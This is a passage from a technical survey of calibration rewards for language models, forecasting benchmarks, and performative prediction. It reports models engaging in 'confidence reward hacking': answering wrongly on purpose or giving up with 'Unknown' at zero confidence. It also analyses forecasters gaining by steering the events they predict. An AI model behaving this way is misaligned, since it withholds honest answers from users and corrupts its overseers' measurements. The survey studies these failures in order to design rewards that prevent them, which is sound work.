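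| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six others | ECE on six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 100% in both settings, as they would if the model reported near-certainty for every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence on HotpotQA and about half elsewhere. Using a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to judge the first one's answers, worked almost as well (ECE of 0.07 and 0.24), but it requires running two large models.

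Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written discussion of uncertainty. Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the discussion, and its responses were less than half as long.

RLCR may reduce accuracy more than these results suggest. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared both methods on mathematics and found 54.8% accuracy for RLCR against 56.9% for the correctness-only reward. With a Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%. The algebra above does not rule out such a gap, because it treats the model's chance of answering correctly, p, as fixed, whereas training is supposed to raise it. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected correctness-only reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward. RLCR therefore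 rewards improvement on hard problems less, which may explain part of the gap.

### When a deliberate error pays more

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by always answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model answers wrongly on purpose because that earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

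Adding 1 for a correct answer solves the problem for the Brier score but not for the log score. If the model receives 1 + ln q when correct and ln(1 − q) when wrong, the honest expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

or p minus the entropy of the outcome. This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65, so a model with a 50% chance expects −0.19 from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberate error. Giving the Brier term too much weight has a similar effect. Doubling it makes the honest expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5.

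Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, using two collections of mathematics problems and HotpotQA-Modified, a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table gives accuracy on the hard questions in each dataset.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| RLCR | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| Correctness, Brier term doubled | 32% | 0% | 10% |
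| Correctness plus log term | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Brier or log term alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On easy HotpotQA-Modified questions, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy only from 63% to 53%, so the model was mostly giving up where its chances were poor. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The break-even points do not always predict when the model gives up. With the same reward, it kept attempting hard BigMath problems that it solved a third of the time, but it abandoned even the easy DeepMath problems, about half of which it could solve after correctness-only training.

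A model that answers "Unknown" with zero confidence is not lying, and a developer might want it to abstain on questions it would probably get wrong. But the user loses a best guess honestly labelled as having a 30% chance of being correct, and a model that stops attempting hard problems has no successes on them to learn from.

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They want f never to fall and g never to rise as q increases, an honest q to give the best expected reward, and that best reward never to fall as p rises. For smooth functions, all of this holds exactly when

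- f′(q) ≥ 0 and q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0 at every confidence
- f ≥ g at the lowest confidence the model can state

The equation means that a small change to an honest confidence gains nothing, so the honest expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). It rises as long as a correct answer gets more than a wrong one at the same confidence. The gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence grows, so only its value at zero confidence needs checking. For RLCR the gap is 2q, which is zero at q = 0, so the reward just passes. With the Brier term doubled, the reward fails because a correct answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0.

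A log reward can avoid favoring wrong answers over right ones at the same confidence if the developer shrinks the log term and rules out extreme confidences. If the lowest permitted confidence is 1/203, or about 0.5%, multiplying the log term by 1/ln 202, about 0.19, makes right and wrong answers earn the same reward at that confidence, and right answers earn more above it. Without shrinking the log term, the lowest permitted confidence would have to be 27%, which is impractical. Trained with the smaller log term, Qwen2.5-3B was about as accurate on every dataset as it was when trained on correctness alone.

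A reward can satisfy these conditions and still harm training. One that satisfies them strictly gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Training with it cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

Developers can also avoid hacking by training confidence separately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts joint methods such as RLCR with two-stage training, which first optimises correctness and then tunes only confidence. If the answers stay fixed in the second stage, the model cannot raise its score by giving worse answers.

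### The same reward from abstention thresholds

The RLCR reward also follows from the abstention rule of the previous section. Multiplying that rule's scores by 1 − t leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged and gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error. Now let the model state a confidence q, and count it as answering whenever q is above t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its reward is

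- ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is correct
- −∫₀^q t dt = −½q² if the answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers only when its stated confidence is at least t, and a rule gives it 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer. Averaged evenly over t from 0 to 1, the reward is half the RLCR reward, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. RLCR therefore trains a model to serve users whose tolerance for error is spread evenly across the full range. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards of 1, 2t − 1 and −1 instead, which average to the full RLCR reward.

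The thresholds need not count equally. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative, continuous weighting with finite totals gives a reward that cannot be hacked. Wu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which emphasise users who want an answer at any risk and users who tolerate almost no risk. These weights produce a log score, but they add up to infinity near 0 and 1, so the average has to leave out the most extreme thresholds. Averaging from 1/203 to 202/203 gives the clipped log reward described above, plus a constant.

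Averaging also worked better in practice than telling the model a threshold. Wu and colleagues first drew a random threshold t for each training example and stated it in the prompt. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also finds nearly identical abstention curves for this method at different thresholds, but reports that models trained with a new method, RLEC, abstain more at higher thresholds.

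Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with the averaged reward and applied thresholds to its stated confidence afterwards. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, its smoothed calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after correctness-only training, and its accuracy was 40%, compared with 36%. Their reinforcement learning algorithm trains a value network alongside the model to predict its reward, and that network had an even lower calibration error of 0.06. The value network is also trained to minimise a squared error, so it learns to estimate the probability of success as a by-product.

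The team works at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, so this is a rare published test of such rewards by a large AI company, though it used a small model. They also asked leading 2025 models for their confidence on the same problems. Accuracy rose clearly with stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, but hardly varied with it for the others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI may have trained its models to produce this pattern, but the comparison cannot show how the difference arose.

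### What the models learn

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new subjects. After training only on mathematics, their Brier-reward model had a calibration error of 0.46 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, down from 0.82 before training and about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.06 it would have scored by stating 0% every time. Some ability did carry over, because a correct answer now had a 70% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, up from 56% before training.

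Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer a possible explanation for this partial transfer. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They then compared these predictions with the probability the models actually gave the correct option (true accuracy) and with how strongly the models favoured one option, right or wrong (consistency).

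On medical topics left out of training, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic problems close to those in training, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across the ten models, the correlation with consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, while the correlation with accuracy appeared later and held only for questions similar to the training ones.

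Consistency among a model's sampled answers is a useful signal of accuracy as long as its errors are scattered. Nakkiran and colleagues found this signal well calibrated in most base models. It fails when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, and on many such questions the models trained by Yax and colleagues predicted high accuracy. How far this applies to RLCR is uncertain, because they used small models that answered without reasoning, and they read the prediction from the network's internal activity instead of having the model write it.

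Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, aims to improve transfer by also asking the model how confident it is that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts two penalties from the RLCR reward, one for correct answers that grows with the squared gap between the model's confidence in its answer and in its reasoning, and one for wrong answers that grows with the square of its confidence in the reasoning. On six datasets unlike the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR. But the chance that a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one was 54% with either method, so RL-ARC brought the general level of confidence closer to the model's accuracy without helping a user find the errors.

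The combined reward is also no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. This bias would improve calibration wherever models are overconfident, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a version with only the penalty for wrong answers had an ECE of 0.15. Under that version, a model still does best by stating its true confidence in the answer.

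Even a proper reward can fail to change a model's existing habit. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On medical diagnosis, the first answer's ECE was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for single-answer RLCR and 0.34 for the correctness-only reward. But the first answer was correct less often than with single-answer RLCR (43% against 55%).

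On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the three-answer model was less well calibrated than ordinary RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13. Its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces during training, and Puri and colleagues found that the model's exploration did not correct this.

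## Scoring forecasts of real events, including forecasts that change the outcome

A model forecasting an outside event usually cannot change what it is predicting, unlike a model rating its own answers. It also cannot have memorised an outcome that is still in the future. Researchers therefore also test models on unresolved questions and score the stated probabilities once the outcomes are known.

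### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Every two weeks, models give probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and the conflict database ACLED. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One of these is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. One leaderboard tests models on their own, and a "tournament" leaderboard also allows search, extra training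 and combinations of models. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered one set of questions.

The benchmark uses the Brier score, but a raw Brier score depends heavily on the questions. Someone who correctly says 50% for coin flips averages 0.25, while someone who says 15% for events with a 5% chance gets a much lower (better) average of 0.0575, despite forecasting less accurately. Today's models and the superforecasters of 2024 answered different questions, so we can't compare their raw scores.

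ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For market questions in the tournament, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market was at 80% and the event happened, the market's error is 0.04. A forecast of 90% has an error of 0.01, so its adjusted score is −0.03. For the data questions, the benchmark treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates both together from all forecasters' scores. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the forecaster's report keeps a proper score proper, unlike the division in a skill score.

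Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the result into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), after adding back the average difficulty. Always saying 50% earns 50, and perfect foresight earns 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds mistakenly called the index strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. For a single question, the index is 100 minus 100 times the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake after a reader pointed it out. The flaw matters little in practice, because averages over hundreds of questions vary so little by chance that the forecaster with the best expected Brier score also has very nearly the best expected index.

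### Models against superforecasters in 2026

On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. By March 2026, the scores were 0.086 and 0.103, and the institute's trend line projected parity around May 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

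Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair. The institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasting for autumn 2026.

However, a contest with current human forecasters gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that specialised systems equal or beat the best humans on traditional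 forecasting questions, and that general models are about six months behind.

Scores on market questions need careful interpretation because tournament models see a market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much seeing the price improves scores. The benchmark's own test models had a median index of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

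Both therefore did better than copying, though the superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 resolved questions. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the 527 entries clearly beat the market and 442 did clearly worse. But this test is harder than Dominus's description suggests, because the adjusted scores compare forecasters with the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price they saw and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084).

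The index also drifts over time, so only scores from the same date are comparable. On market questions, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August without any change in their forecasts, because the average difficulty that the benchmark adds back had risen.

### Leaked answers

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so many researchers test models on past events and try to withhold anything published later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that information about the outcome can still leak in. A model's training data may extend past its stated cutoff, and a search restricted to old pages may return one that somebody has since updated.

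Even a few leaked answers can change the result of a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaked answers gave a system perfect scores on just 3% of typical questions, its average score would fall by about 0.003, the entire gap between this system and the superforecaster median. The system's test on live questions covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus.

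### Rare events and prizes for first place

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. The table compares two forecasts of an event whose true probability is 1%, with both scores as losses.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Log if it happens | Expected Brier | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 9.2 | 0.0100 | 0.092 |

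If an event has a 1% chance of happening, forecasting 0.01% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier loss by 1% and the expected log loss by 65%. A good rank on ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk. The log score is much better at measuring this ability, but its penalty is infinite when an event forecast at 0% happens, so evaluators who use it usually have to limit how extreme a forecast can be.

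A contest can also undo the incentive to report honestly that a proper score provides. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. A forecaster who reports 61% instead wins outright if the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Their expected Brier score is slightly worse, but the prize depends only on finishing first. With many questions, exaggeration still helps a forecaster who would otherwise finish in the middle, because it makes both very good and very bad totals more likely. Jens Witkowski and colleagues analyse this problem in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* and propose holding a lottery for each event, with better odds for better scores. The prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, so luck plays a larger part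 in the result.

Public leaderboards create some of the same temptation, because first place brings most of the publicity and a developer can enter several versions of a system.

### Training on resolved events

Resolved questions can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them machine-generated. Combining seven of its forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.193, which was not significantly different from that of OpenAI's o1, and better calibration than o1. This training has its own leakage problem, because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, a question about who holds an office in June can reveal who won an election in May.

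The training algorithm can matter as much as the score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded models with the log score and found that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, made them extremely overconfident. In a simulation with 20 categories of questions, each with its own true probability, GRPO drove the forecasts to 1% for every category below 50% and to 99% for every category above 50%.

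They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using data from real experiments. Expected calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with three alternatives. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for all four because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed GRPO's poor calibration.

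GRPO has the model write a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result to decide which responses to make more likely. The division causes the overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the group consists of two forecasts, 70% and 80%. The 80% forecast gets 0.13 more reward if the event happens, and the 70% forecast gets 0.41 more if it does not. On average, the 70% forecast gets about 0.03 more reward.

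After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two leads are the same size, so only how often each forecast scores higher matters. The 80% forecast scores higher 70% of the time. For the same reason, 90% then beats 80%, and so on up to the highest forecast allowed, so a proper score ends up rewarding overconfidence. In larger groups, the division does not make the leads exactly equal, but it still favours overconfidence. Once most forecasts are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it.

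Leaving out the division fixes this. On average, the remaining quantity is proportional to a forecast's true advantage over the model's other forecasts. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, avoid the division and also produced well-calibrated models. Turtel and colleagues dropped the division from their version of GRPO too. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but trained models only with the log score.

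### When the forecast changes the event

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecast does not affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in an early paper on scoring rules (1956), as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Published forecasts can violate it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money, which would make the failure more likely.

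Suppose that publishing a probability q makes the event's true probability 0.3 + 0.5q. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after publication, is 0.6. It has an expected Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 1 makes the true probability 0.8 and costs only 0.20. For any report, the expected loss is

q² − 2q(0.3 + 0.5q) + (0.3 + 0.5q) = 0.3 − 0.1q,

so every step towards certainty pays. The score rewards a report that is wrong by 20 points and that also makes the event more likely. The forecaster gains by reducing the event's own uncertainty, which a forecast normally cannot change.

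*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For each rule, some cases have exactly one self-consistent forecast, but a different report scores better. How far the best report can be from the true probability depends on how strongly the forecast moves that probability. In the example, this influence is 0.5, because each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true probability by half a point. With the Brier score and two outcomes, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most half the influence, which is 25 points in the example.

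For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can choose a proper rule that makes the error as small as desired. The proof uses rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the report q. In the example, the reward e^(50q) × (y − q + 0.02) makes 62% the best report, and the true probability is then 61%. But the same small misreport reduces the expected reward about 4,000 times as much near 67% as near 50%, so training on this reward would do little to make a model accurate about events near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

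With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome, the remaining error is at least roughly proportional to that influence. In 948 random simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

### Ways to remove the incentive

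One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. In the "counterfactual oracle" that Stuart Armstrong proposed, a random draw occasionally seals a forecast, and the system receives a score only in those cases, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. However, its forecasts describe a world in which nobody has seen them. If the event in the example has a 50% chance when the forecast stays sealed, the oracle should forecast 50%, even though publishing that number raises the chance to 55%. All the training data also has to come from forecasts that nobody could use.

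Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, proposes pairing two predictors and scoring each by the other's loss minus its own. The uncertainty of the event adds the same amount to both losses and cancels out, so neither predictor gains by making the event more predictable. Suppose the published forecast in the example is the average of their two reports. If one reports 60% and the other 100%, the average is 80% and the true probability becomes 70%. The 100% report then has an expected loss of 0.30, and the 60% report has 0.22. In this example, 60% is the best report whatever the other predictor reports. But the method needs two predictors that are about equally well informed, because one that knows more than the other about a possible outcome could still gain by steering events towards it.

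Training can also settle on self-consistent forecasts by itself. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that, under suitable conditions, this happens when developers repeatedly publish a forecast, observe the results and retrain as though the forecast had not affected them. In the example, a first forecast of 50% leads to 55%, then 57.5%, and eventually 60%. The forecasts published along the way are inaccurate, and the process may not settle if forecasts influence the outcome too strongly.

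Some events also have several self-consistent forecasts. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make a run exactly as likely as forecast. Retraining that starts below 60% moves the forecast to 10%, and retraining that starts above 60% moves it to 90%, so the probability of a run depends on the first forecast. Maximising the expected score directly would be worse for the bank, because the best forecast under the Brier score is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely.

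A language model trained on past events cannot earn a higher reward by influencing them, because they happened before it made its forecasts. But if people read and act on a model's live forecasts, reinforcement learning on those forecasts could reward the model for influencing the outcomes.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation in forecasts of yes-or-no events, but its model includes audits that someone would have to carry out. The 2025 paper on conditional forecasts considers forecasts that depend on further information, such as what people do in response. A forecaster might give one probability of a bank run if the government guarantees deposits and another if it does not. Publishing these probabilities may change what the government does without making either of them wrong. But if the government bases its choice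 on them, the forecaster can still gain by misreporting, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 for decisions based on expert forecasts. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random, which can restore the incentive to report honestly but means occasionally taking an action that looks worse.
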